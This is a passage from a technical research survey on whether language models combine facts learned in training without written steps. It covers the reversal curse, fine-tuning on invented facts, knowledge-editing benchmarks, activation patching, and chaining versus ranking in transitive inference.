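These models had only been pretrained, with no further training to answer questions. The prompt contained no worked examples, and answers were limited to ten tokens, which left no room for written steps. The failure doesn't reveal a limit of transformers in general, because the same research programme had earlier found that a transformer with fewer than 100 million parameters quickly became almost perfect at following links in its prompt when its training data included examples of the task. Some of the open models that Detkov and colleagues tested can also follow such links. The most likely explanation is that ordinary web text contains too few examples to teach the skill efficiently. *Physics of Language Models* therefore recommends adding simple two-hop examples early in pretraining rather than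 in later stages.

Results for facts stored in the weights are harder to carry over to large models. Even if small models can't combine isolated facts at all, that is compatible with Gemini 3 Pro doing so well on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, because the facts in those questions probably weren't isolated. The particular pairings were new, but a large training corpus must contain many other sentences that combine facts about chemical elements, US states or Nobel prizewinners. Small models can also succeed when the facts have appeared in other combinations.

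The importance of exposure also fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion about why countries are easier bridges than years. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear near each other in long documents can substitute for sentences that combine them.

The numbers from these experiments shouldn't be applied to frontier models. Frontier models see most of their text only a few times, so nothing in their training is equivalent to continuing for 50 times longer than it takes to memorise 40,000 facts. However, Wang and colleagues found that almost no extra training is needed when combined facts are common enough. Architecture also matters. Most of the models that never learned to combine isolated facts were standard transformers, which need a second copy of each fact. Looped models can avoid this. If press reports that GPT-6 Astra is looped are correct, it may depend less on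 exposure than the models in these studies.

The growth in data requirements is more likely to carry over, because the number of possible combinations rises with each hop regardless of model size. Natural text seldom chains four facts in one sentence, and it doesn't supply examples in the proportions that Yao and colleagues needed. That would help explain why every model in Greenblatt's test scored at or near chance on four-hop questions when answering without written steps. A shortage of layers would produce the same result, but if the problem is data, training on progressively longer chains should help without any change to the architecture, as it did for GPT-2 small.

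## Invented facts added to a trained model by fine-tuning

Models trained from scratch on artificial facts are small and have seen no other data, so a capable model may not fail in the same ways. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of texts, lets researchers test a capable model on facts they control. They invent people and places, fine-tune the model on statements about them, and ask about each statement separately to confirm that the model can recall it. Then they ask a question whose answer follows from the statements but appears in none of them.

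The model can already process English, and its pretraining data included many sentences about marriages and birthplaces. If it recalls every premise and still gets the conclusion wrong, either it can't apply the rule or it can't use these particular facts. Putting the same facts in the prompt helps to distinguish between the two explanations.

### The reversal curse

The simplest version of the test needs only one premise. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*." In one set of 30 facts the name always came before the description, and in another the description came first. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept the name and description in the same order. A third set gave facts in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are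 reversible.

When the question followed the order of the training text, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time (a description is harder to reproduce exactly). When the question reversed the order, accuracy was 0.1% for descriptions and 0.0% for names. In that case, the model assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Neither changing the model's size nor enlarging the dataset from 3,000 documents to 40,000 made a difference. Yet GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so a model can be capable of applying the rule and still fail to apply it to what it learned in training.

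Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows in which order the training text gave the names, and GPT-4 may have avoided discussing private individuals. However, Llama models that had not been trained to refuse requests showed the same gap.

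The failure makes sense because a model trained to predict the next word learns to produce the film after "Daphne Barrington is the director of", but isn't trained to produce her name after the film. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training on forward facts leaves the weights for the reverse question at zero, so the right name scores the same as every wrong one.

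One early remedy, from Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, was to train models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. Another is to blank out words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to restore them. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that this raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity questions from near zero to 45.0% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and that a BERT model trained in a similar way reached 86.4%. Accuracy stayed at 0% if they never blanked out the name.

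These models succeed because their training already includes the reverse task. The sentence "___ is the director of *A Journey Through Time*" differs from the reversed question only in word order. Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart, as if the model had stored two separate facts. Even if the reversed sentence is absent from the training text, a correct answer after this kind of training is poor evidence of inference.

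A reversal question also needs a valid answer. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". If Ann is a dentist, a given dentist may still be someone else. Berglund and colleagues avoided this problem by writing descriptions meant to fit only one person. But a model that reverses every statement, even when the reverse doesn't follow, would do well on their test. The BERT models that Kassner and colleagues trained from scratch had this fault.

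### Combining two invented facts

Balesni and colleagues extended the method to two premises. They invented 693 couples and a birth city for each second partner. For 450 couples, the training data contained the two single facts (the marriage and the birthplace) and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers tested the model on the two-hop questions. Each item was worded in 30 ways, so the training data had (450 × 4 + 243 × 2) × 30 = 68,580 questions with answers.

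All four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, recalled the single facts and answered most two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, Balesni and colleagues could also measure the probability of the right city, which was about the same as that of a city taken from another question.

Llama's success with written steps depended partly on worked examples in the training data. When Balesni and colleagues removed these examples, Llama still recalled the individual facts but did much worse at combining them in writing. No mixture of training data raised its accuracy above chance when it answered immediately.

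They then tested whether the layer-order account explained the failure. If fine-tuning stored each fact at a random depth, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time, and the model should get about 50% right. To make the order correct every time, they trained only the lower layers of Llama on the first facts and only higher layers on the second facts. Accuracy on immediate answers stayed at chance. They also added a training signal that rewarded the model for representing the bridge entity partway through its layers. The model learned to do this for the couples in the training questions but not for other couples.

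The result is less surprising in light of the models trained from scratch. The facts about the 243 test couples were what Wang and colleagues call isolated, because the training text never combined them with anything. Wang and colleagues' model also scored zero on isolated facts. Their storage argument suggests that Balesni and colleagues' training data also did little to favour composition over memorisation. There were N single facts about the 450 couples but only N/2 two-hop facts, so memorising everything meant storing 1.5N facts, while composing could require up to 2N. Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of two-hop to single facts may have been too low. They also used no weight decay and went through the data only once.

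Immediate answers rose above chance when both facts about a couple appeared in the same training document. This may not be two-hop reasoning, since a model trained on text with "Russ" and "Showing" close together can associate the two without using Hay. Placing facts about three other couples between the two relevant facts lowered accuracy, but it stayed above chance. That doesn't rule out association, because a model that linked Russ with all four cities in the document would still do better than guessing among all the cities in the test. With ten other couples, accuracy fell to chance. Without fine-tuning, Llama also did better than chance when the prompt contained the two facts along with facts about ten other couples.

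The most informative success came from two-hop questions that joined an invented fact to a real one. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama that an invented person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, had Scala as her favourite programming language, then asked who created her favourite language. They built 17 small datasets like this, covering different kinds of entity. Llama recalled more than 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

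Balesni and colleagues argue that shortcuts can't explain this result because the people are invented. But some answers are still easy to guess. For example, a model asked for someone's country of birth could guess Finland from the surname Virtanen. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, reran a slightly larger version of the test and found that Llama scored 8% before fine-tuning on the invented facts and 17% afterwards. When the question named the real entity directly, it scored 67%. So Llama did combine some of the facts, but much less often than the 20% suggests. Balesni and colleagues present their figure as proof that latent two-hop reasoning exists. Shi treats nearly the same figure as a failure to be fixed, which is compatible with that claim.

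### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning and prompting more systematically. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either by fine-tuning or by placing the training documents in its prompt. They compared the probabilities it gave to several possible answers, so it could not write out steps.

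On the reversed questions about celebrities, the model was almost always right when the facts were in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. Each question had four options, so guessing would have scored 25%. The fine-tuned model scored lower because it tended to choose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the question. Its score reflects this bias as well as an inability to reverse facts.

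For another test, Lampinen and colleagues wrote syllogisms with meaningless words, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", which together imply that all troff are yomp. The fine-tuned model scored above chance, but the same model scored much higher with the facts in its prompt. Word association could explain some of the fine-tuned model's success. Because troff and yomp both appeared with glon in the training text, the model might link them without using the meaning of "all". This shortcut gives wrong answers for most other forms of syllogism. For example, if some troff are glon and some glon are yomp, nothing follows about troff and yomp.

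The richest test used a hierarchy of 110 real categories, such as dogs and mammals, with invented words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model scored above chance even on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related facts helped. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles and, separately, that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds through the wings, without reversing the first statement. Putting the facts in the prompt still gave better results overall than fine-tuning, but it helped very little when the model had read only one fact about a category and had to work out everything else about it.

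These comparisons show that the fine-tuned model mostly didn't fail because it was ignorant of the rules, since the same model could apply them to text in its prompt. The comparisons also led to a remedy, in which Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training documents in its prompt and write down what followed from them, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. The resulting model often did better than one with the original facts in its prompt. However, this defeats the purpose of testing reasoning, because many of the conclusions are now written in the training data.

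### Writing out the premises first

If models reason well about text in the prompt, they might do better by first writing down what they remember. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to do this in three stages. They first fine-tuned it on invented facts, including a simplified version of the hierarchy with 350 categories, then on a few examples of useful reasoning, in which a stronger model recalled related facts, questioned itself and checked its answers. Finally, they used reinforcement learning on 974 questions, rewarding correct answers.

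The model had to give every correct answer to a question, and both omissions and errors lowered its score. On syllogisms, it did about as well as a model with all the training documents in its prompt. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't explain this, because models that had the same kind of training but answered without written reasoning did worse.

The model trained to recall facts in writing had learned a procedure it could also apply to other facts in its weights. The first stage had included a second hierarchy, with different names and partly different kinds of properties, which neither later stage used. The model reasoned about this hierarchy nearly as well as about the first. By contrast, adding ready-made conclusions to the training data did not help with the second hierarchy, for which nobody had written any.

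Strict reversals, in which no other facts lead to the answer, remained difficult. Recalling related facts doesn't help with them. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model failed on the reversed celebrity questions even with 16 attempts. It failed even though Chaudhry and colleagues had also trained it to produce every celebrity's name, which removes one of the biases in the earlier study. With written reasoning, the model did better but remained far behind one given the facts in its prompt.

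In one successful answer, the model was asked which free-diver swam with the mythical Kraken. It went through one celebrity after another, recalling each one's description (Cassidy Hammond was an architect, Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards), until it found a match. It recalled each fact in the order it had learned, from name to description, and never reversed one. This is a legitimate way to reach the answer, but it works only if the model produces the right name and recalls the description accurately. The dataset had just 120 celebrities, and the same search would be impractical among millions of people without some way to narrow it down.

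### Questions about edited facts

Researchers can also create new conclusions by changing a real fact instead of inventing people. Those who study knowledge editing, which means altering particular facts in a trained model, use two collections of questions built this way. MQuAKE (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) changes one or more facts in a chain and tests whether the model can give the new end of the chain. RippleEdits (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests several kinds of consequence of a changed fact.

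Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model that Kyoto is in Portugal. If a question then asks which country the noodle shop in Kyoto is in, the right answer is "Portugal", the word that the training taught the model to say about Kyoto. If it asks for the capital of the country where Kyoto is, the answer is Lisbon. Portugal is then the bridge entity, and the model has to use the new fact to find an old one. The second kind of question tests inference much better but is rarer in MQuAKE. In Shi's main set of 300 two-hop cases, 241 had the newly taught entity as their answer. With ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, scored 71% on this set but only 30% on a separate set made up entirely of the second kind.

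Another weakness of edited facts, which invented ones avoid, is that the model still remembers the old fact. One edit in MQuAKE says that gelato was created in Portugal. Asked for the capital of the country gelato comes from, a fine-tuned model answered "Rome". The model may be unable to combine facts, or it may have combined the old ones correctly. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, also object that random changes produce implausible facts, and they removed logically invalid edits from MQuAKE before using it. They built a set of more realistic updates, such as the appointment of invented people as chief executives and government officials.

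Gao and colleagues argue that updating knowledge depends more on reasoning than on memory, so a model should practise using each new fact. They wrote a background story for every update, had a model write multi-hop questions that depended on it, and trained another copy of the model to answer them without seeing the story. On questions that needed two or three of the new facts, the trained model scored 71.9% without writing out intermediate steps, compared with 62.5% when the practice questions each used a single fact and 36.5% with ordinary fine-tuning. All three scores are far above the chance-level results that Balesni and colleagues found, but Gao and colleagues used a larger model, and their chains of facts also involved companies and governments it already knew.

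### How fine-tuning stores a fact

A competing explanation is that the model can reason well enough, but fine-tuning stores the fact where the model can't use it for reasoning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) taught six small models obscure facts from a biomedical and an academic database. The models recalled at least 97% of the facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-hop questions. Dai and colleagues then copied the model's hidden state for the head entity from one layer into another and let the model continue from there, much as Biran and colleagues did with real facts. With the best choice of layers, accuracy was 2.2 to 6.2 times as high as before. Copying adds no information from outside the model, so the model must already have stored the facts in some form.

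Some of the questions have doubtful answer keys. One asks which gene or protein is expressed in the embryo, and its only accepted answer is "IGFBP3", though thousands of genes are expressed there. The two-hop question built on it asks about a drug that targets such a gene, so it also has many correct answers, but the key accepts only one. Such keys lower the measured accuracy, but they don't easily explain why copying a hidden state would raise that accuracy.

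Shi gives a more specific explanation. In the question about gelato, the phrase "the country where gelato originated" should put the model in nearly the same state as the word "Portugal" does. Shi claims that fine-tuning only teaches the model to say "Portugal" as an answer, which happens in the last layers, while the second hop needs Portugal as an entity from the middle layers on.

The evidence comes from a patching experiment:

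1. Give the original model a neutral sentence, "This is about Portugal", and record its hidden state at the last word.
2. Give the fine-tuned model the two-hop question, and stop at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge entity.
3. Replace the hidden state there, at one of the middle layers, with the recorded one.
4. Let the model continue, and check whether it now answers "Lisbon".

Shi used 213 questions in which the new fact leads to an old one. When these were phrased as unfinished sentences, replacing the state raised the accuracy of fine-tuned Qwen2.5 from at most 28% to about 55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%, so the improvement depended on inserting the right entity. On other questions, Shi found that inserting the entity in a late layer didn't help, presumably because the second lookup had already begun without it.

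Shi then changed the training so that the model would produce the right state by itself. The usual training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, gets an extra term:

L_read = ‖h(d) − e(o)‖² / ‖e(o)‖²

Here d is a description of the bridge entity, such as "the country of origin of gelato", and h(d) is the model's hidden state at the end of it. The target e(o) is the original model's hidden state when it reads the entity's name, "Portugal", in the neutral sentence. The term is zero when the two states are identical. A second term keeps the states for other subjects, such as other foods, from changing. The training data contains no multi-hop questions.

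The table shows how often three models answered the 213 questions correctly without writing out steps. The first row gives results for the original facts, and the other rows give results for the edited ones.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original facts, before any editing | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| With practice questions from another model | 27% | 34% | 31% |
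| With the model's own multi-hop questions | 34% | 38% | 38% |
| With Shi's extra terms | 71% | 62% | 63% |

With the extra terms, the models used the new facts more successfully than they had used their original knowledge. The scoring was generous, since it accepted the right answer anywhere in the reply to either of two wordings of the question. Under a stricter rule all the scores fell, but the models with the extra terms still did best, followed by the unedited models on the original facts. About a quarter of the test questions contained a description that also appeared in training, and the models did just as well on the rest. On Balesni and colleagues' questions about invented people and real entities, Llama's accuracy rose from 17% to 49%, compared with 67% when the question named the entity.

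These results count against the idea that models mainly lack practice at reasoning. Shi's version of Gao and colleagues' approach (the fourth row of the table) improved on ordinary fine-tuning by only four to eight points. However, it used about five questions per fact and much smaller models, and it is described as adding questions but not background stories, so it may not be a fair test of the full method. Shi also tested Dai and colleagues' remedy, which trains a middle layer to match a deeper one. Dai and colleagues had reported that it nearly doubled accuracy on Qwen2.5, but in Shi's test it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all three models.

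Shi's claim that the reasoning is intact goes further than the evidence. Inserting the state for "Portugal" does the first hop for the model and leaves something close to a one-hop question. The experiment shows that the second lookup often works when the bridge entity is supplied in the right form. Finding that entity is half of a two-hop inference, so whether failing to produce it in that form counts as a storage failure or a reasoning failure is partly a matter of definition. Even in the original, unedited models, which recalled 86% to 91% of the second facts, the second lookup succeeded only 57% to 68% of the time after the right entity was inserted. Some of that shortfall may come from the artificial insertion.

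The extra training also damages a model's recall of other facts. Among facts with the same relation as the edited one but a different subject, the models got wrong between 34% and 54% of those they had answered correctly before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning did even more damage. A tester who fine-tunes a model on new facts should therefore check that it still answers correctly about the real facts the questions rely on.

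### When the second fact is new as well

In all of Shi's tests, the model already knew both the bridge entity, such as Portugal, and the fact about it. The account therefore doesn't directly explain the chance-level scores for Russ, Hay and Showing, where the model had no earlier knowledge of Hay to match.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* deals with that case, using an eight-layer transformer trained from scratch on artificial facts. As in Wang and colleagues' study, some facts also appeared in two-hop training questions and others only on their own, but this test combined them in all four ways:

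| First fact | Second fact | Result on new two-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Used in two-hop questions | Used in two-hop questions | Near-perfect after long training |
| Only on its own | Used in two-hop questions | Partial success, later in training |
| Used in two-hop questions | Only on its own | Failure |
| Only on its own | Only on its own | Failure |

Only the second fact determined whether the model could succeed at all. This matches the pattern in Balesni and colleagues' results, which they found surprising. When an invented fact was followed by a real one, the real one had probably appeared in many combinations during pretraining, whereas when both were invented, the second had appeared only on its own. Karmim and colleagues' models failed on isolated people, which fits the same pattern.

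Like Wang and colleagues, the researchers conclude that the lower layers find the bridge entity but the upper layers can't look up an isolated fact about it. They explain that when the model recalls only that fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers just turn it into a word. Patching supports the claim about the lower layers. Replacing the bridge entity's hidden state with one from a different fact about the same entity often left the answer unchanged, so the lower layers had represented the entity in a consistent form.

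To test the claim about the upper layers, the researchers trained only those layers on the isolated facts, with hidden states instead of words as input. Accuracy on the failing questions rose substantially, even though the training included no two-hop questions. Running the same layers twice, as Zhang and Chen's Baton does, also worked.

In Shi's explanation, the first hop produces the bridge entity in a form that the second hop can't use. In the transformer trained from scratch, the first hop produces it correctly, but the second fact isn't stored where the second hop can use it. Both explanations can be right, because Shi's second facts were real, and pretraining had probably stored them in a usable way. With two invented facts, a model may have both problems, and correcting the bridge entity alone might not be enough.

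Shi's patching method could test this on Balesni and colleagues' couples. A researcher would record the fine-tuned model's state when it processes "Hay", insert that state into the question about Russ's spouse at each layer in turn, and note the layer at which the model stops answering "Showing". Inserting the state in the first layers should work under either explanation, because it is almost the same as writing the name in the question. If the insertion stops working at a much earlier layer than it does for real entities such as Portugal, the upper layers probably lack the second fact. If it works up to the same layer, the problem is how the model represents Russ's spouse.

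## Whether transitive questions are answered by chaining or by ranking

Fine-tuned models often recall two invented facts but fail to combine them. Surprisingly, much smaller networks trained only on statements such as "A is taller than B" and "B is taller than C" often answer correctly that A is taller than C. They may be doing something easier than combining facts.

### Ten towers and nine premises

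Suppose a tester invents ten towers, A to J, and states only that each is taller than the next. Of the 45 possible pairs, nine are premises and the other 36 are unstated conclusions. One way to work out that C is taller than G is chaining: C is taller than D, D than E, E than F, and F than G. This takes four premises and three bridge entities (D, E and F).

Fifteen of the 36 unstated pairs can be answered without chaining or ranking. In the premises, A is always the taller tower and J always the shorter, while every other tower is taller once and shorter once. A model that uses this pattern can answer every question about A or J. If it guesses on the other 21 pairs, it will get about 71% of all 36 right. In general, 2n − 5 of the unstated pairs in an order of n items involve an end item. The same shortcut would score higher in shorter orders, with 80% for seven items and 92% for five, where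 only one unstated pair (B and D) avoids both ends.

Even the other 21 pairs don't require chaining. Suppose that the model learns one number for each tower, its score, and picks the tower with the higher score. To get the nine premises right, the scores must satisfy

s(A) > s(B) > s(C) > … > s(J).

These nine inequalities also determine the order within each of the other 36 pairs. The model can compare C with G without looking up D, E or F, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. This method is ranking, and it works even if the model has not learned that "taller than" is transitive.

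A model could instead memorise nine separate answers. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, explains why training may favour scores. If neighbours must differ by at least γ and training also penalises large weights, the cheapest solution for N items puts them on a line at equal intervals:

sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2), for i from 0 to N − 1.

For the ten towers, the scores would run from −4.5γ to 4.5γ. Singh trained one-layer transformers on neighbouring pairs from ordered lists of 10, 15 and 20 items, and the models' internal representations of the items lined up in roughly the right order. The end items lay further out than the formula predicts, probably because real training keeps rewarding wider gaps. Widening the gap between A and B moves only one score away from zero, while widening a gap in the middle moves many.

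The model didn't keep the ranking. Its accuracy on unstated pairs rose well after it had learned the premises, then fell, and Singh reports results from the peak. The experiment therefore shows that a small transformer can learn a ranking, but not that the ranking will last as training continues.

### How errors change with distance

Chaining and ranking should lead to different errors. Define the distance between two items as the number of premises that separate them. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, describe ranking as a comparison of noisy scores, which gives the right answer with probability

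P(correct) = Φ(d/σ),

where d is the distance, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Scores that are far apart are hard to confuse, so accuracy rises with distance.

In their model of chaining, a reasoner follows the premises one step at a time and guesses if it runs out of steps before reaching the answer, so accuracy falls with distance. A simpler version assumes that the model uses each premise correctly with probability p and guesses if any step fails, which gives an accuracy of ½ + ½pᵈ at distance d. The table uses σ = 3 and p = 0.9. Its last column is for a model that uses only the fact that A always wins and J always loses.

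| Distance | Ranking | Chaining | Noticing only A and J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 91% | 63% |
| 4 | 91% | 83% | 67% |
| 7 | 99% | 74% | 83% |

Psychologists call the rise in accuracy with distance the symbolic distance effect. They have found it in people, monkeys and other animals, and it is one reason to doubt that animals solve these problems through step-by-step deduction.

As the last column shows, the effect alone doesn't prove that a model has ranked all the items. Distant pairs are more likely to include A or J, so a model that has learned only which items are at the ends also improves with distance. Russin and colleagues avoid this problem by never asking about the end items. A model with perfect accuracy has no errors to compare, so Singh measured how strongly each model preferred the right answer. This preference grew with distance even when accuracy had reached its maximum.

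### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared the same task with the premises stored in the model's weights and with the premises given in the prompt. They trained two-layer transformers to order seven images of handwritten characters, using only questions about images next to each other in the order.

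When the order stayed the same throughout training, the model learned it in its weights. It then scored above chance at every distance, and its accuracy rose with distance.

When each example had a new order and the prompt included all its neighbouring pairs, the model learned to find the matching pair and copy its answer. It did very well on stated pairs but was at chance on unstated pairs that didn't include an end item. It did better on unstated pairs with an end item, and because these make up nine of the 15 unstated pairs in an order of seven, an average over all 15 would have hidden the failure on the other six.

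The model could answer questions about unstated pairs from the prompt if its training had included such questions, so the failure was not a limit of the architecture. It could also do so after training on linear regression, in which it saw inputs paired with numerical outputs and had to predict the output for a new input. That task contains no orderings, but Geerts and colleagues argue that it teaches the model to give each item a number. After this training, accuracy rose with distance, as it would if the model were ranking the items. So a model can rank items from its prompt, but whether it does depends on its earlier training.

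The success with facts in the weights may also reflect a bias that happens to suit ordered relations. Nothing in the training showed that the relation was transitive. If the relation had been "beat in their last match", A beating B and B beating C would not have shown whether A beat C, but a model with one score per player would still have picked A. Kassner and colleagues' BERT models showed a similar bias when they treated every relation as symmetric.

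Russin and colleagues found a similar contrast in larger models. They tested open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on familiar orders, such as countries by population, and on new orders that ranked 11 people by height. The prompt gave no premises for the familiar orders and all ten premises, shuffled, for the new ones. When the models had to answer immediately, 15 of 18 were more accurate on familiar orders, and less accurate on new ones, as the distance between the two items in the order increased. Forty people who did a similar task with pictures showed the same reversal, and they took longer to answer as distance increased only for new orders.

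The results for familiar orders show that models compare items as if they had scores. They don't show that models worked out those scores from neighbouring pairs, because a model has probably read some of them directly, such as the populations of many countries. The results for new orders include neighbouring pairs (distance one), whose answers are stated in the prompt. A model that copied those answers and guessed the rest would also do worse beyond distance one, so the results would be evidence of chaining only if accuracy kept falling from distance two onwards.

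The models' written reasoning is better evidence of whether they chain or rank. Russin and colleagues cut the reasoning off at various lengths and measured how much text a model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of 19 models, new orders required more text than familiar ones, and the amount grew with the distance between the two items.

They also altered the internal states of one model, Qwen3-32B. Erasing the direction that represented rank lowered the model's accuracy on a familiar order, but not when it reasoned in writing from the prompt. Disabling 32 of its 4,096 attention heads, chosen because they read the relevant premises during reasoning, had roughly the opposite effect. This suggests that the model uses separate mechanisms for ranking and chaining, a conclusion that doesn't depend on assumptions about noise.

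### When written steps help

If written reasoning lets a model chain, it should help most when the chain is long, but Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) found cases of the opposite in *Boule or Baguette?*. They fine-tuned language models to judge whether statements in propositional logic were true, either by answering directly or by writing a proof first. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

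Writing a proof generally helped on "broad" sets, which contain many different statements but need relatively few steps. It hurt on "deep" and narrow sets. The deepest set concerned the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must contain at least two pigeons). On this set, direct answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate than answers with proofs. In many of the failures, the model never finished its proof. All the models learned from fixed proofs, so the result may not apply to models that develop their own way of reasoning through reinforcement learning.

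Tong and colleagues studied the trade-off in a simpler setting by training one-layer transformers on transitive relations. The items form separate branches, as if the towers stood in different cities and the premises compared only those in the same city. A true statement links two items on the same branch, and a false one links items on different branches. Giving each item a single score can't solve this task, because a statement linking two branches is false whatever the scores are.

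But the task allows another shortcut. The false statements never reverse two items on the same branch, so a model only needs to learn which items share a branch, not their order. The written steps suit this shortcut because they list every other item on the second item's branch before giving a verdict.

As the number of branches grew, models that answered directly did much worse on distances beyond those in training, while models that wrote out the list stayed accurate. Direct answering had the advantage when the branches were longer. Doubling the network's width doubled the branch length that a direct model could learn, but raised it only about 1.4 times for a model that wrote out its steps. Tong and colleagues explain that these small models give every token about equal attention, so each item matters less as the list grows. Large models don't have to work this way, and Tong and colleagues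 don't claim that this mechanism explains the failures on logic.

### Clues in the prompt

Real test questions often contain other clues. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that generates questions about relations, including comparisons of size, weight and age. One sample gives 19 statements about 20 objects, such as "Pill is smaller than Pliers", and asks whether the pill is smaller than an oyster. The program can control the order of the statements and which of the two objects comes first in each.

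Nearly all the models tested did better when the statements followed the order of the items, or its exact reverse, than when the statements were shuffled. Sorted statements make chaining easier, because each link follows the last. They also make ranking trivial, because an item's position in the prompt can serve as its score. A test with sorted statements therefore can't show which method a model used.

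Models did best when statements about familiar objects matched the objects' real sizes, worse when random strings replaced the objects, and worst when the statements reversed the real sizes. Some did worse than chance on the reversed orders. This pattern suggests that models rely partly on a stored ranking. Russin and colleagues found that more written reasoning raised accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of 110 combinations of model and subject, so a model can often overcome its stored ranking if it has room to work through the premises.

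Geerts and colleagues tested whether a suggestion could change how models answer ReCogLab questions from the prompt. They told models to imagine the items on a number line or on a circle, and to reply only "yes" or "no". The number line worked better for all but the smallest model. Its advantage was larger when the order in the prompt conflicted with real sizes, which fits the idea that ranking can help with new orders too.

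An earlier study, *Reasoning or a Semblance of it?* (Mehrafarin, Eshghi and Konstas, 2024), found that models could sometimes answer without one of the premises. It tested Llama 2 and Flan-T5, both now old, on questions that came with two supporting facts. These were multiple-choice science questions from QASC and two-hop questions from Press and colleagues' Bamboogle. The study calls the questions transitive, but most would count as composition in this report.

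On QASC, shuffling the words within each fact made little difference. Removing the answer's keywords from the facts lowered accuracy by 14 to 34 points, which Mehrafarin and colleagues take as a sign that models were spotting keywords. But this also removes the end of the chain, so a model that reasoned correctly would lose accuracy too. The Bamboogle results are clearer evidence. Flan-T5 scored 96 out of 100 with both facts and 95 with only the second, which contains the answer. Llama 2 13B scored 74 with both facts, 63 when their words were shuffled, and 10 when the answers were also turned into gibberish that no longer looked like names or dates. It had probably often looked for a name or date that suited the question.

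### Relations that resist ranking

A single score works for height because any two towers of different heights have a definite order, but containment leaves some pairs unordered. Kyoto and Osaka, for example, are both in Japan, and neither city contains the other.

A model could score places by size, giving each shop one, each city two and Japan three. It would correctly accept that the noodle shop is in Japan and reject the claim that Japan is in the noodle shop, but it would also wrongly accept that the bookshop is in Kyoto. A containment test can therefore distinguish chaining from ranking only if it includes false statements about pairs of places where neither contains the other. If every false statement is a reversal of a true one, a model can answer correctly by comparing sizes.

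A single score for each place isn't enough to answer questions about containment, but a model still might not have to chain. It could give each place a range of numbers, such as 0–100 for Japan, 0–40 for Kyoto, 50–90 for Osaka and 10–11 for the noodle shop, then check whether one range lies within another. "Lies within" is transitive for ranges, just as "greater than" is for single numbers, so the model could compare the noodle shop with Japan directly.

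Kinship is harder to reduce to a comparison because the relation can change at each step. A parent's sister is an aunt, and an aunt's child is a cousin. Scoring people by generation would place an aunt one generation above her niece, but it would not distinguish her from others in that generation. To name her, a model has to identify the parent first, unless it has stored the composed relation or has some other shortcut. BERT's near-zero score on composition in Kassner and colleagues' experiment is consistent with this, since the relations there were random and provided no order for ranking.

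Friendship doesn't put people in an order either. In ReCogLab's social networks, a message can pass only between friends, and the model has to find the shortest route. Liu and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as the route got longer, which is what we would expect if models were chaining. In larger networks, models from 2024 were reliable only up to about six steps.

Some relations are circular. December comes before January, so no line can represent the order of the months faithfully. When Singh looked for ordered lines inside a small language model, the months were the weakest of three examples, behind digits and size words.

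### Choosing rules and held-out pairs

Ranking is a legitimate way to answer if the test is about whether a model can draw unstated conclusions. Nobody told the model that C is taller than G, and the scores that give the answer came from the premises. But the model derived those scores during training, so a correct answer doesn't show that it can link several facts when it receives a question. Kinship and other composed relations test this better than height or age. Containment can also work if the false statements include both reversals and pairs of places that aren't comparable. ReCogLab generates incomparable pairs by arranging items in random trees instead of a single line, which also allows questions whose correct answer is "unknown".

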